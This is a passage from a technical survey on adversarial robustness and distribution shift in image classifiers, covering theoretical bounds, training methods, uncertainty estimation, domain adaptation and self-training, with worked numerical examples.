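For n = 500, this limit on the distance is 0.10 when the error rate is 1 per cent and 0.21 when it is one in a million. Making errors 10,000 times rarer only doubles the limit. The trained networks came close to it, so they were about as robust as they could be given their error rates.

This argument applies only if the classifier makes some errors. A network whose units square their inputs reached a perfect solution when trained on an unlimited supply of new points. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another approach, based on distances between data points. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, and two on the outer sphere about 1.84. A feature derived from this pattern gives a classifier that is nearly perfect even when points are perturbed by up to an eighth of the gap between the spheres.

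Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a more general result for inputs whose entries lie between 0 and 1, which together fill a high-dimensional cube. With two or more classes, the classifier assigns at most half the cube to at least one of them. Call this class c. The rest covers at least half the cube, and in high dimensions nearly every point is a short distance from any region that large. The points that are safely inside c, more than ε from the rest, have a total volume of at most exp(−2πε²)/(2πε). If the inputs of class c have a density of at most U, then the share of them that are misclassified or within Euclidean distance ε of an error is at least

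1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

If the class fills the cube evenly, U = 1, and at ε = 1 the share is at least 99.97 per cent. A perturbation of length 1 is tiny for a CIFAR-10 picture, because the diagonal of the cube is about 55. A related theorem covers attackers who can change only some of the entries. For the same class, changing 150 of the 3,072 entries is enough to cause misclassification for 99.9 per cent of the inputs.

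### How concentrated are the data?

Real pictures fill the cube unevenly. If a class used only half of the range of each of the 3,072 entries, its density would be 2³⁰⁷², and the bound would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18, a third of the cube's diagonal. Photographs are far more concentrated than that, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. The formula is also uninformative for the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 0.031 on the change to each pixel, even when U = 1.

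Shafahi and colleagues recognized that their theorem doesn't apply if pictures lie exactly on a surface of lower dimension, because their density is then infinite. They pointed out that adding a little noise to every pixel gives the surface some volume, so the theorem applies to the noisy pictures. But if the noise is slight, the density is still enormous and the bound is weak.

Shafahi and colleagues also showed that high dimension alone doesn't make classifiers fragile. Replacing each pixel of a digit with a two-by-two block of identical pixels quadruples the number of dimensions, but it also doubles the Euclidean length of both the picture and the perturbation needed to fool each classifier. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were far easier to fool than networks trained on these enlarged digits, even though the pictures have about the same number of dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues attribute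 this at least partly to CIFAR-10's greater variety, which makes its classes less concentrated. They conclude that whether adversarial examples are inevitable is an "ill-posed" question, since the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the measure of distance.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have nearly all its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. Conversely, if each class is concentrated in its own region and the regions are far enough apart, a robust classifier exists. For data near several flat, low-dimensional surfaces, they constructed classifiers whose certified regions follow the shape of the data and can extend much farther than a ball in some directions.

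There is direct evidence that the geometry of handwritten digits allows networks to be more robust than they are. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1 per cent of MNIST digits but was on average 6.59 away from a digit. An ordinary network had a similar error rate, 0.7 per cent, but its errors were only 1.3 away on average, so it was much more fragile than its error rate required.

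### Does robustness cost accuracy?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes data for which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label y is 1 or −1. One strong feature equals y 95 per cent of the time and −y otherwise. Suppose there are also 10,000 weak features, each an independent Gaussian with mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches y 99.9 per cent of the time.

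An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift the mean of the average from 0.03y to −0.03y. The average is then right only 0.1 per cent of the time, while the strong feature alone is right 95 per cent of the time with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 1 − δ on this distribution has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ, so 99 per cent ordinary accuracy allows at most 19 per cent robust accuracy. More data can't raise this limit, because it applies even to a learner that knows the distribution exactly.

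The size of the attack is crucial because the means of each weak feature in the two classes are 0.06 apart, so an attacker who can change each feature by that much can make the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. Yang and colleagues reply that such classes are not separated, whereas the classes in the image collections are separated by more than the usual attacks can cross. They conclude that the conflict isn't intrinsic to image classification. On MNIST, they trained a network with TRADES that had 99.6 per cent ordinary accuracy and 98.7 per cent accuracy under a ten-step gradient attack. With ordinary training, the same network had 99.5 and 86.0 per cent.

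This reply answers the claim that accuracy and robustness must conflict, but it leaves open a weaker claim that Tsipras and colleagues also make. Even when a robust classifier exists, networks may get some of their accuracy from fragile features, which training for robustness takes away. In their experiments, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy on MNIST when there were few training examples and reduced it when there were many. We would expect this of a prior, since it helps most when data are scarce and hurts accuracy once the data support a more detailed rule.

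### The exact condition

For two classes and Euclidean distance, *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2019) proves that the lowest robust error any classifier can achieve at radius ε equals the smallest share of the data that must be removed to leave the classes 2ε apart. In the example on the line, with ε = 0.6, removing the point at 3 leaves a gap of 1.5, which is more than the required 1.2. The lowest robust error is therefore one in eight, and a boundary at 3.2 achieves it. The boundary at 3.5 is within 0.6 of both 3 and 4, so its robust error is two in eight. The middle of the gap therefore isn't always the most robust place for the boundary.

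Whether a robust classifier exists depends on how much probability mass lies within 2ε of the other class. High dimension matters only through its effect on this mass. For standard image datasets, the mass seems to be close to zero, but we are inferring that from samples.

Głuch and Urbanke also tried to convert an accurate classifier into a robust one, but random smoothing alone doesn't always work. Suppose class A fills a disc of radius 1 centred at (−2, 0), class B fills an equal disc centred at (2, 0), and a classifier answers A inside the first disc and B everywhere else. It is always right on the data. But if it votes over copies of each input with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1.5, B wins everywhere, because most of the noisy copies land in empty space, where the classifier's answers don't affect its accuracy on the data.

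Their solution is to use unlabelled data. They divide the space into random cells, each narrower than the gap between the classes, and give each cell the majority answer among the data points in it, so empty space doesn't affect the result. But the guarantee is weak in high dimensions, because the gap has to be larger than the attack radius by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the dimension. For CIFAR-10, the gap would have to be thousands of times the radius. The factor is much smaller if the data lie on a low-dimensional surface, so the manifold assumption makes the guarantee stronger.

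### What training produces instead

Yang and colleagues compared several training methods on CIFAR-10. To measure roughness, they took the largest ratio of score change to input change that a search could find within the attack limit for each test picture, then averaged these ratios. Gradient regularization penalizes steep slopes at the training pictures.

| Training method | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Roughness |
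|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8 | 0.0 | 426 |
| Gradient regularization | 80.7 | 21.3 | 29 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5 | 43.5 | 26 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.5 | 48.6 | 13 |

The smoothest network is also the most robust, but smoothness doesn't fully explain robustness. Gradient regularization makes the network almost as smooth as adversarial training does, but gives only half the accuracy under attack.

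The TRADES network kept about 91 per cent accuracy under attack on its training pictures, compared with 48.6 per cent on test pictures. It was therefore close to the ideal classifier around the pictures it had seen, but not around new ones. More data narrows this gap, as the previous section explained, and Yang and colleagues also narrowed it with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. On SVHN, dropout raised the accuracy of a TRADES network under attack from 54.4 to 62.4 per cent and its ordinary accuracy from 91.9 to 94.1 per cent. On CIFAR-10, TRADES gained less, and plain adversarial training improved only in ordinary accuracy, from 83.5 to 85.2 per cent. The accuracies under attack were measured with a ten-step attack, so they are upper estimates.

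Training can move a network away from a robust solution, so lack of data can't be the whole explanation. Gilmer and colleagues set the parameters of the network with squaring units so that it classified both spheres perfectly, then trained it as usual. The average loss kept falling, but after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples again. Greater confidence on typical points lowers the average loss, while errors on points that almost never occur add almost nothing to it.

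### Averaging the clusters

An implicit bias is a preference for some solutions over others that comes from the training procedure, not from a term in the loss. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, studied its effect on data that fit the cluster assumption exactly. Each class consists of several tight clusters whose centres point in nearly perpendicular directions. They proved that gradient descent with very small steps leads a two-layer ReLU network to a solution that classifies new points well but fails under small perturbations, even though a far more robust network of the same kind exists.

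For example, suppose there are 100 clusters, and each centre has a single entry equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, with the 1 in a different position for each cluster. The first 50 clusters belong to class A and the last 50 to class B. Any two centres are 1.41 apart, so a nearest-centre classifier tolerates perturbations of length up to 0.71 at each centre. A network that sums the first 50 entries, sums the last 50, and picks the class with the larger sum is also right at every centre. But if an attacker lowers each of the first 50 entries of the first centre by 0.01 and raises each of the last 50 by 0.01, both sums become 0.5. This perturbation has a length of only 0.1, and the input still has 0.99 in its first entry and values no larger than 0.01 in size elsewhere.

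With k clusters, the distance to a tie is the length of the centres divided by √k, so the network becomes more fragile as k grows. Roughly the same perturbation works for every input of a class, because it always points against the same average.

Training tends to produce the averaging solution because it needs less total weight. Each of its two neurons has a weight vector of length √50, or about 7.1, for a total of 14.1. A network with a separate detector for each cluster needs 100 weight vectors of length at least 1 to produce the same scores, for a total of at least 100. Gradient descent tends towards the network with the largest margin relative to its total weight, but a large margin in this sense doesn't imply that inputs are far from the decision boundary. Adding neurons doesn't change this, since the proof covers networks with many more parameters than training examples.

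Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Averaging*, analysed training on clusters with exactly perpendicular centres and proved that each neuron's weights do approach an average of cluster centres. They also found a remedy, which is to train with labels that name the cluster instead of just the class. The network then has to tell the first cluster from the second, and a neuron that responds equally to both doesn't help it do that. They proved that a network trained with these labels reaches the best possible robustness when its cluster scores are combined into a class prediction. Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 gave results in the same direction.

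The choice of activation can also affect robustness. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replaced the ReLU with a version that raises its output to a power. In the example, a ReLU neuron with weights of length 1 that points at the average of the A centres gives 0.14 for each of them, or 7.1 in total. A neuron that points at a single centre gives 1 for that centre and 0 for the others. Early in training, a neuron turns towards the direction with the largest total, which for the ReLU is the average. Cubing the outputs reduces the average direction's total to 0.14 but leaves the single centre's total at 1, so neurons specialize in individual clusters. Cubing also suppresses the many small changes that the attacker relied on.

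A trained network can therefore be fragile even when the cluster assumption holds. To be robust, it must also represent the clusters separately, and training on ordinary class labels doesn't require that. These proofs cover only two-layer networks and very tidy clusters, so we don't yet know how much of the fragility of deep image classifiers comes from averaging.

The manifold assumption can fail in a similar way. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) lists two more proofs that trained two-layer networks have adversarial examples. In one, by Melamed and colleagues, the data lie exactly on a low-dimensional flat surface. No training example has a component perpendicular to the surface, so training never corrects the random initial weights in those directions, and an attacker can exploit them.

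### Features that predict but break

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that networks are fragile because they learn patterns that really predict the label. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does after the worst allowed perturbation. The weak features in the model of Tsipras and colleagues are useful but not robust, and ordinary training does not penalize a network for using them.

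To test this on real pictures, they created a training set that looks entirely mislabelled:

1. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and pick a new class at random, such as cat.
2. Add a small adversarial perturbation that makes an ordinary network classify the picture as a cat. To a person it still looks like a dog.
3. Label the picture "cat" and add it to the new training set.

They then trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels. Its accuracy was 63.3 per cent on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10 per cent, and 87.9 per cent on Restricted ImageNet. Networks trained on the original pictures reached 95.3 and 96.6 per cent. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also help to classify unaltered pictures.

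In a harder version, the new label depended on the original class, so every dog might be relabelled as a cat. The visible content then predicted the new label perfectly in training but predicted the wrong class in the test. Accuracy was still 43.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 64.4 per cent on Restricted ImageNet. Fragile patterns also explain why adversarial examples often fool several networks, since networks trained on similar data will probably learn the same patterns.

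Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. They altered the training pictures to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used, then trained a new network on them without any attacks. The new network had good accuracy on ordinary test pictures and considerable robustness to attacks, so some of the robustness comes from the data rather than the training method.

There are two qualifications. When the new labels are random, the perturbation may also alter robust features slightly, and Goh showed that a network can gain a little accuracy from these changes. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a network can't learn anything useful, so fragile features are not the only cause of adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues accept both points. They suggest that robust training is best understood as imposing a prior on which features a network may use,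 based on a human choice of what counts as a small change.

This account is consistent with the separation that Yang and colleagues measured, because an image can contain enough robust information to identify its class and also many fragile patterns that are easier to learn.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, explain how fragility can arise in otherwise good features. In their model, an input is a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary, plus noise. They prove that ordinary training of a two-layer ReLU network finds useful features but also adds a small amount of nearly every pattern to each neuron. A normal input contains so few patterns that this mixture has almost no effect. But an attacker can add a little of every pattern, and the small effects add up. The network therefore has near-perfect ordinary accuracy and almost no robustness, even with unlimited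 training data.

They also proved that adversarial training removes the mixture and keeps most of each feature. They tested this on a 34-layer residual network for CIFAR-10. After ordinary training, the network had over 80 per cent accuracy on unmodified images and no robustness. Adversarial training then changed the direction of most neurons' weights only slightly, but it raised robust accuracy to over 42 per cent. Accuracy on unmodified images fell but stayed above 65 per cent. In this case, adversarial training seems to clean up existing features more than it replaces them.

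A more recent explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features must then share directions, so changing one also disturbs others. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argued that adversarial examples exploit this interference, and found that adversarial training reduces superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) suggests that this happens because the network loses its non-robust features and then has fewer to represent.

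Elimadi trained small models to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. In one experiment, 30 features were strong (values multiplied by 6) and 70 were weak (values divided by 5). At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At two of these levels, the ordinary model dropped none.

However, the experiment's design almost guarantees this result. The attack was a tenth of the average length of an input, or roughly 0.9 when a tenth of the features are active. A weak feature is never larger than 0.2, so the attack is several times larger than it needs to be to erase or fake one. Elimadi also chose the levels of sparsity because the effect appears there. The models reconstruct their inputs instead of classifying them, so the idea is plausible but still needs a test on a real image classifier.

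### How many parameters smoothness takes

A network may also be too small to be smooth. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a network with p parameters that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions has a Lipschitz constant of order at least

√(nd / p)

MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. For a network with a million parameters, the bound is √(60,000 × 784 / 1,000,000), or about 7, ignoring constants. Lowering it to 1 would take about 47 million parameters, although roughly 60,000 are enough just to fit the labels.

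The proof starts from the fact that when the input dimension d is high, a smooth function takes nearly the same value at almost every input. Any particular smooth function therefore has a probability of only about exp(−nd/L²) of matching the noise in n labels, where L is the Lipschitz constant. A network with p parameters can represent only about exp(p) functions that differ noticeably from one another. For one of them to match the noise, p must be at least about nd/L², which gives the bound.

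Several conditions limit what this implies for real networks. The labels must contain noise, and the network must fit the training data more closely than a perfect predictor of the true pattern would. The inputs must be spread out over all d dimensions, or be a mixture of clusters that are, and have a typical length of about 1. The network's scores must change gradually with its parameters, and the parameters can't be extremely large. MNIST labels, however, have little noise, and digits vary in far fewer than 784 directions. If the effective dimension were 20, the bound for a million parameters would be only 1.1.

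The distance-based classifier of Yang and colleagues is consistent with this. Applying it to the MNIST training set requires storing 60,000 images of 784 numbers each, which is the same 47 million. A large network has enough parameters for a smooth solution of this kind, but Frei and colleagues showed that gradient descent may still find a fragile one.

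## Do the assumptions help when the data change without an attacker?

A distribution shift, such as one caused by a hospital's new scanner, may move inputs much further than an adversarial perturbation does, and smoothness guarantees little at such distances. The cluster assumption can still help under larger shifts, as long as the clusters keep their labels and the learner can still tell which label belongs to which cluster.

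### What smoothness guarantees

Suppose the inputs move from a distribution P to a distribution Q, and each input keeps its label as it moves. The Wasserstein distance ρ between P and Q is the smallest average distance the inputs have to travel. If the loss has Lipschitz constant L, an input that moves from x to x′ changes its loss by at most L‖x′ − x‖. Averaging over all inputs gives

average loss on Q ≤ average loss on P + Lρ

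With ρ = 0.1 and L = 2, the average loss rises by at most 0.2, whether every input moves by 0.1 or one input in ten moves by 1.

For a two-class model whose score is positive for one class and negative for the other, the ramp loss is 1 if the sign is wrong, 0 if the sign is right and the score is at least 1 in size, and falls in a straight line in between. The share of wrong answers can't exceed the average ramp loss, so if the average was 0.1 before the shift, at most 30 per cent of the answers are wrong afterwards.

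The bound stops being useful even for barely visible changes. Darkening a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.01 in each of its 3,072 numbers moves it by about 0.55 in Euclidean distance. With L = 2, the bound allows the loss to rise by 1.1, which is more than the ramp loss can reach. The network may well handle the darker pictures, but the bound doesn't guarantee that.

A change in the mix of inputs causes a similar problem. Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*, mention a vehicle class that is half cars and half motorcycles in the training data but 90 per cent motorcycles in use. Turning the first mix into the second means changing 40 per cent of the vehicles from cars to motorcycles. If pictures of cars and motorcycles are typically 10 apart, ρ is 4. Smoothness in the input doesn't limit the error if the labels change, for instance because doctors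 revise the definition of a disease. The error can then rise to any level even though the inputs don't move.

### Recognizing unfamiliar inputs

Smoothness can also be used to detect inputs that are far from the training data. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) distinguishes shifts that show a known object in a new context, such as a sketch instead of a photograph, from shifts that introduce new objects. No available label is right for a new object, so the most useful response from a classifier is low confidence, but ordinary networks often report high confidence.

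Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, work out what an ideal model would do if nothing at all is known about labels outside the training domain. If the worst case decides, the best prediction there is uniform, and the best prediction overall is a mixture:

p(y|x) = p(familiar) · (the model's prediction) + p(unfamiliar) · (1 / number of classes)

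Suppose a ten-class model gives "cat" a probability of 0.95, but the input has only a 20 per cent chance of being familiar. Mixing the model's prediction with a uniform one for unfamiliar inputs gives "cat" a probability of 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.27. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this is conservative, since an unfamiliar pickup truck is probably still related to the class "truck". They argue that estimating how familiar an input is requires the model's uncertainty to grow with distance from the training data, which they call distance awareness.

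Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), from van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, measures the distance directly. The network turns an input into features and compares them with a centre for each class. If the root-mean-square difference per entry is s, the score for that class is

exp(−s² / 2σ²)

*probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty methods, uses σ = 0.1, so a difference of 0.1 scores 0.61 and a difference of 0.3 scores 0.01. If every class has a low score, the input probably belongs to none of them.

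This works only if unfamiliar inputs really do land far from the centres in feature space, and an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant doesn't ensure that. A function that maps every input to the same point never magnifies a change, so it is perfectly smooth, but it makes a cat and a page of static indistinguishable. This is feature collapse. The features also need a lower limit on how much they shrink distances:

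a‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ b‖x − x′‖ with a > 0

Functions that satisfy both limits are bi-Lipschitz.

DUQ encourages this with a penalty on the squared length g of the gradient of the summed class scores. A one-sided penalty, proportional to max(0, g − 1), only discourages steep slopes. The two-sided version, (g − 1)², also discourages flat ones, so g = 0.2 gives a penalty of 0.64 instead of 0. In a test with two crescent-shaped classes, only the two-sided penalty made the network uncertain everywhere away from the data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation speculative, because a gradient has only one direction and the features could still collapse along all the others. *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2021) reports that their follow-up work found such collapse.

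Liu and colleagues' spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) makes two changes to an ordinary network. The first, spectral normalization, controls how much the hidden layers change distances between inputs by limiting the largest singular value of each layer's weights. Many image networks consist of residual blocks, which compute x + g(x). If g has a Lipschitz constant c below 1, it can cancel only part of the difference between two inputs, so the block multiplies distances by at least 1 − c and at most 1 + c. The lower limit may be weak, since with c = 0.5, ten blocks could still shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its original size.

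The second change replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which nearby inputs have similar outputs and uncertainty grows away from the data. On the two crescents, only the two changes together kept the network from being confident in places with no data. SNGP also did better than other single-network methods on several image and language benchmarks. Spectral normalization also seems easier to train with than the gradient penalty used in DUQ. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that attempts to train DUQ on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet failed, attributes the failures to the gradient penalty, and says that switching to spectral normalization solved the problem.

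Sensitivity to input changes can have a drawback, which van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate with two features. Each usually lies between −3 and 3, and only the first determines the label. An input of (1, 1000) is therefore far from anything in the training data. The model should raise an alarm if the second feature is a blood value, but ignore it if it is the temperature on a distant planet. The correct response can't be determined from the labels, and requiring a network to register every change may make classification harder.

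### Fitting the clusters of a new domain

A learner that detects a shift still needs a way to answer correctly under it. The cluster assumption offers one if the learner has unlabelled inputs from the new domain. Researchers call the labelled data the source and the unlabelled data the target.

An older approach, domain adversarial training, trains a network to produce similar features for both domains. A second network, the discriminator, predicts from an input's features which domain it came from, and the main network learns features that make the discriminator fail while still predicting the source labels. But a flexible network can match the two sets of features with the classes mixed up. For example, it can map the target's 3s to where the source's 8s lie, so that the domains match perfectly but every one of those 3s is misclassified.

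Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, use the target's clusters to rule out some of these solutions. Their first method, VADA, minimizes

label loss on the source + λ_d · domain loss + λ_s · V(source) + λ_t · [V(target) + H(target)]

where H is the entropy penalty and V is the penalty from virtual adversarial training. The last two terms apply the cluster assumption to the target.

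The label loss still ties the boundary to the source, and the best boundary for handwritten digits may cut through a cluster of house numbers. The second method, DIRT-T, therefore continues without the source:

1. Start from the trained VADA network and discard the source data.
2. Keep a frozen copy of the current network as a teacher.
3. Train the network on target inputs to reduce λ_t · [V + H] plus β times the divergence between the teacher's predictions and its own.
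4. Make the result the new teacher and repeat from step 3.

A small change in the weights can change the predictions a great deal, so the divergence term limits how far the decision boundary moves in each update. When Shu and colleagues removed the term on a pair of object datasets with no obvious clusters, accuracy began to fall immediately.

The table gives accuracy on the target in per cent. STL-10 is a collection of photographs with nearly the same classes as CIFAR-10.

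| Source and target | Source labels only | Domain adversarial | VADA without V | VADA | DIRT-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to SVHN | 40.9 | 60.6 | 66.8 | 73.3 | 76.5 |
| SVHN to MNIST | 82.4 | 68.3 | 83.1 | 94.5 | 99.4 |
| Synthetic to real traffic signs | 86.2 | 97.5 | 98.4 | 99.2 | 99.6 |
| STL-10 to CIFAR-10 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 68.6 | 71.4 | 73.3 |

In the second row, matching the domains alone lowered the network's accuracy, but adding the cluster terms raised it above its original level. Adding the smoothness penalty V to the entropy penalty raised accuracy in every row.

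Two details make these results weaker evidence for a general prior. Shu and colleagues chose the weights λ and β using 1,000 labelled target examples, which a learner facing a new domain may not have. All these networks also first rescaled each picture so that its overall brightness and contrast didn't matter. Without that step, DIRT-T reached only 54.5 per cent from MNIST to SVHN, 22 points lower than with it. Building in this one specific fact about pictures therefore helped more than VADA and DIRT-T, which together added 16 points to domain adversarial training.

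### How neighbours correct wrong labels

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, explain when self-training removes errors from its own pseudo-labels. They call two inputs neighbours if some small or harmless change to one coincides with some such change to the other. A class satisfies expansion with factor c if every sufficiently small set V of its members has a neighbourhood at least c times as probable:

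P(neighbourhood of V) ≥ c · P(V)

where the right side can't exceed 1. Expansion rules out a small island within a class, cut off from the rest.

Suppose the pseudo-labels are wrong for 10 per cent of a class and c = 6. The neighbourhood of the wrongly labelled part covers at least 60 per cent of the class, so it includes correctly labelled examples that make up at least 50 per cent of the class. A classifier that must give neighbours the same answer can keep the errors only by contradicting those correct pseudo-labels. Correcting the errors contradicts far fewer pseudo-labels, only those on the 10 per cent.

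The theorem also needs the classes to be separate. Let μ limit the share of inputs that an allowed change can carry into another class. The classifier that best balances agreement with the pseudo-labels against consistency between neighbours then has

new error ≤ 2/(c − 1) · old error + 2c/(c − 1) · μ

If the pseudo-labels are wrong for 15 per cent of every class, c = 6 and μ = 0.5 per cent, the new error is at most 6 + 1.2 = 7.2 per cent. With c = 3.5, the limit is 13.4 per cent, only slightly below the original 15. The theorem applies only if c is above 3 and the pseudo-labels are wrong for less than a third of each class. The network trained only on MNIST labels got 59 per cent of house numbers wrong, so the theorem does not apply to that shift.

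A user can't easily check expansion. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, each class is a round cloud in d dimensions with a radius of about 1, and neighbours are at most 1/√d apart. When d = 10,000, neighbours are at most 0.01 apart, but two random members of a class are about 1.41 apart, so practically no two training examples are neighbours. The chains of neighbours run through inputs that nobody has collected, and the network has to generalise to them. Wei and colleagues looked for such chains among the outputs of an image generator and found correctly classified neighbours for misclassified pictures.

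Cai and colleagues adapt the argument to a shift between subpopulations. In their example, the dogs in the source might be poodles eating dog food, and those in the target Labradors eating meat. The initial classifier, or teacher, may be wrong about every Labrador. It only has to be right more often than wrong within each source group, where the correct label must lead every other label by a share γ, and each source group must form one expanding whole with its target counterpart. The learner then picks the classifier that agrees best with the teacher on the source, among those that are inconsistent on at most a share μ of all inputs. Its error on the target is at most

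max((c + 1)/(c − 1), 3) · 8rμ/γ

where no group's share grows by more than a factor r. For the vehicles, r = 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. With c = 3, γ = 0.8 and μ = 0.1 per cent, the error is at most 5.4 per cent. With μ = 1 per cent the limit is 54 per cent, so the guarantee is only meaningful if the groups are very cleanly separated. In a test on shifts between subpopulations of ImageNet classes, FixMatch beat methods that match the two domains by over 8 per cent, which agrees with the theory without testing its conditions.

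### A cluster crosses the boundary

Both theorems require some connection between the old labels and the new clusters. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) gives an example of what happens without it. Class A starts at the point (1, 1) and class B at (−1, −1). The classifier uses only the second coordinate and predicts A if it is positive, so it is always right.

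The data then shift, moving class A to (1, −1/3) and class B to (−1, 1/3). Each class is still a tight cluster with a wide gap to the other, but both have crossed the old boundary, so the classifier gets every input wrong. Self-training labels all of A as B and all of B as A, then fits a classifier that separates these groups with a large margin. The new classifier uses the first coordinate and predicts B when it is positive. It has zero loss on the pseudo-labels, and its boundary lies in the empty space between the clusters, as the cluster assumption requires, but it still gets every input wrong, now by a wider margin. More unlabelled data from the shifted distribution can't help, because all of it gets the wrong label.

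The cluster assumption holds throughout, but the step that identifies each cluster fails. Keeping the old labelled points would solve this case. The old and new positions of A are 1.33 apart, and no point of A is ever within 2.1 of a point of B. A rule that makes predictions constant within 0.7 of every point therefore connects the two positions of A without connecting either to B, as in the theorem of Cai and colleagues.

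### Shifts that happen gradually

Kumar and colleagues study another remedy, gradual self-training, which uses unlabelled data collected during the change. For each successive batch, the latest classifier labels the data, and a new classifier is trained on those labels. In their example, A passes through (1, 1/3) and B through (−1, −1/3), where the old classifier is still correct, but by a small margin. If self-training requires a larger margin at this point, the new classifier has to rely more on the first coordinate, and it then remains correct when the classes finish moving.

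Kumar and colleagues measure each step by the largest distance that any input has to travel, not the average. This distance ρ must be smaller than the margin 1/R that the classifier tries to keep. Their bound for one step is

new loss ≤ 2/(1 − ρR) · old loss + (lowest possible loss) + (sampling error)

With R = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the first factor is 4. If the loss starts at 1 per cent and we ignore the other terms, the limit on the loss rises to 4, 16 and then 64 per cent over three steps. Kumar and colleagues also construct data on which the actual loss doubles every two steps, so a long series of small shifts can be as bad as a single large one. If a classifier starts with no loss, its loss stays at zero as long as the classes remain separable and data are unlimited.

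Gradual self-training did better in experiments than the bound suggests. On school portraits from American yearbooks, a network trained to recognize gender in pictures from 1905 to 1935 had 98 per cent accuracy on other pictures from those years, but 75 per cent on pictures from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later pictures raised this to 77 per cent, and gradual self-training through the years between raised it to 84 per cent. On MNIST digits that slowly rotate by up to 60 degrees, a network trained only on digits from the start of the rotation had 32 per cent accuracy on those at the end. Direct self-training reached 33 per cent and gradual self-training 88 per cent. Self-training on all the unlabelled digits without regard to their order reached only 38 per cent, so most of the benefit came from the order.

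Self-training also needs regularization, because a network already fits its own labels perfectly and can otherwise stay unchanged. In a further test on the rotating digits, accuracy was 84 per cent with regularization, 46 per cent without it, and 44 per cent when the pseudo-labels were probabilities instead of definite classes. In ordinary training, more data usually closes the gap between regularized and unregularized networks, but it did not do so here.

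Gradual self-training needs intermediate data that lie between the source and the target. In another version of the experiment, each batch replaced a few more upright digits with fully rotated ones, so the mixture changed slowly but each replacement was a jump of about 55 degrees. Gradual self-training then reached 33.5 per cent accuracy, about the same as self-training directly on the target.

### Adapting while in use

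A deployed model often has neither the source data nor a supply of intermediate data, only the inputs it is asked to classify. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, adapt the model on those inputs by entropy minimization. Tent changes only the normalization layers, which shift and rescale each channel of features, and which hold less than 1 per cent of the parameters. For each batch of test inputs, it

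1. recomputes the mean and spread of each channel from the batch, replacing the values stored in training,
2. predicts the labels, and
3. adjusts the scale and shift of each channel by one gradient step that lowers the average entropy of the predictions. The change takes effect from the next batch.

Wang and colleagues tested Tent on standard sets of pictures artificially corrupted in 15 ways, including noise, blur and weather effects. On the most heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, Tent reduced the error from 40.8 per cent to 14.3. The first step alone reduced it to 17.3, so the entropy rule contributed 3 of the 26.5 points. Its share was larger on corrupted ImageNet pictures, where the first step alone left an error of 49.9 per cent and Tent reached 44.0.

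Tent failed on the harder shift from MNIST digits to SVHN house numbers, where it raised the error of an MNIST-trained network from 71.3 to 79.8 per cent. Entropy minimization strengthens whichever class is ahead, so it helps only when the leading class is mostly right. In Kumar and colleagues' example, the old classifier could lower its entropy on the shifted data by scaling up its scores, which would leave it highly confident in its wrong predictions.

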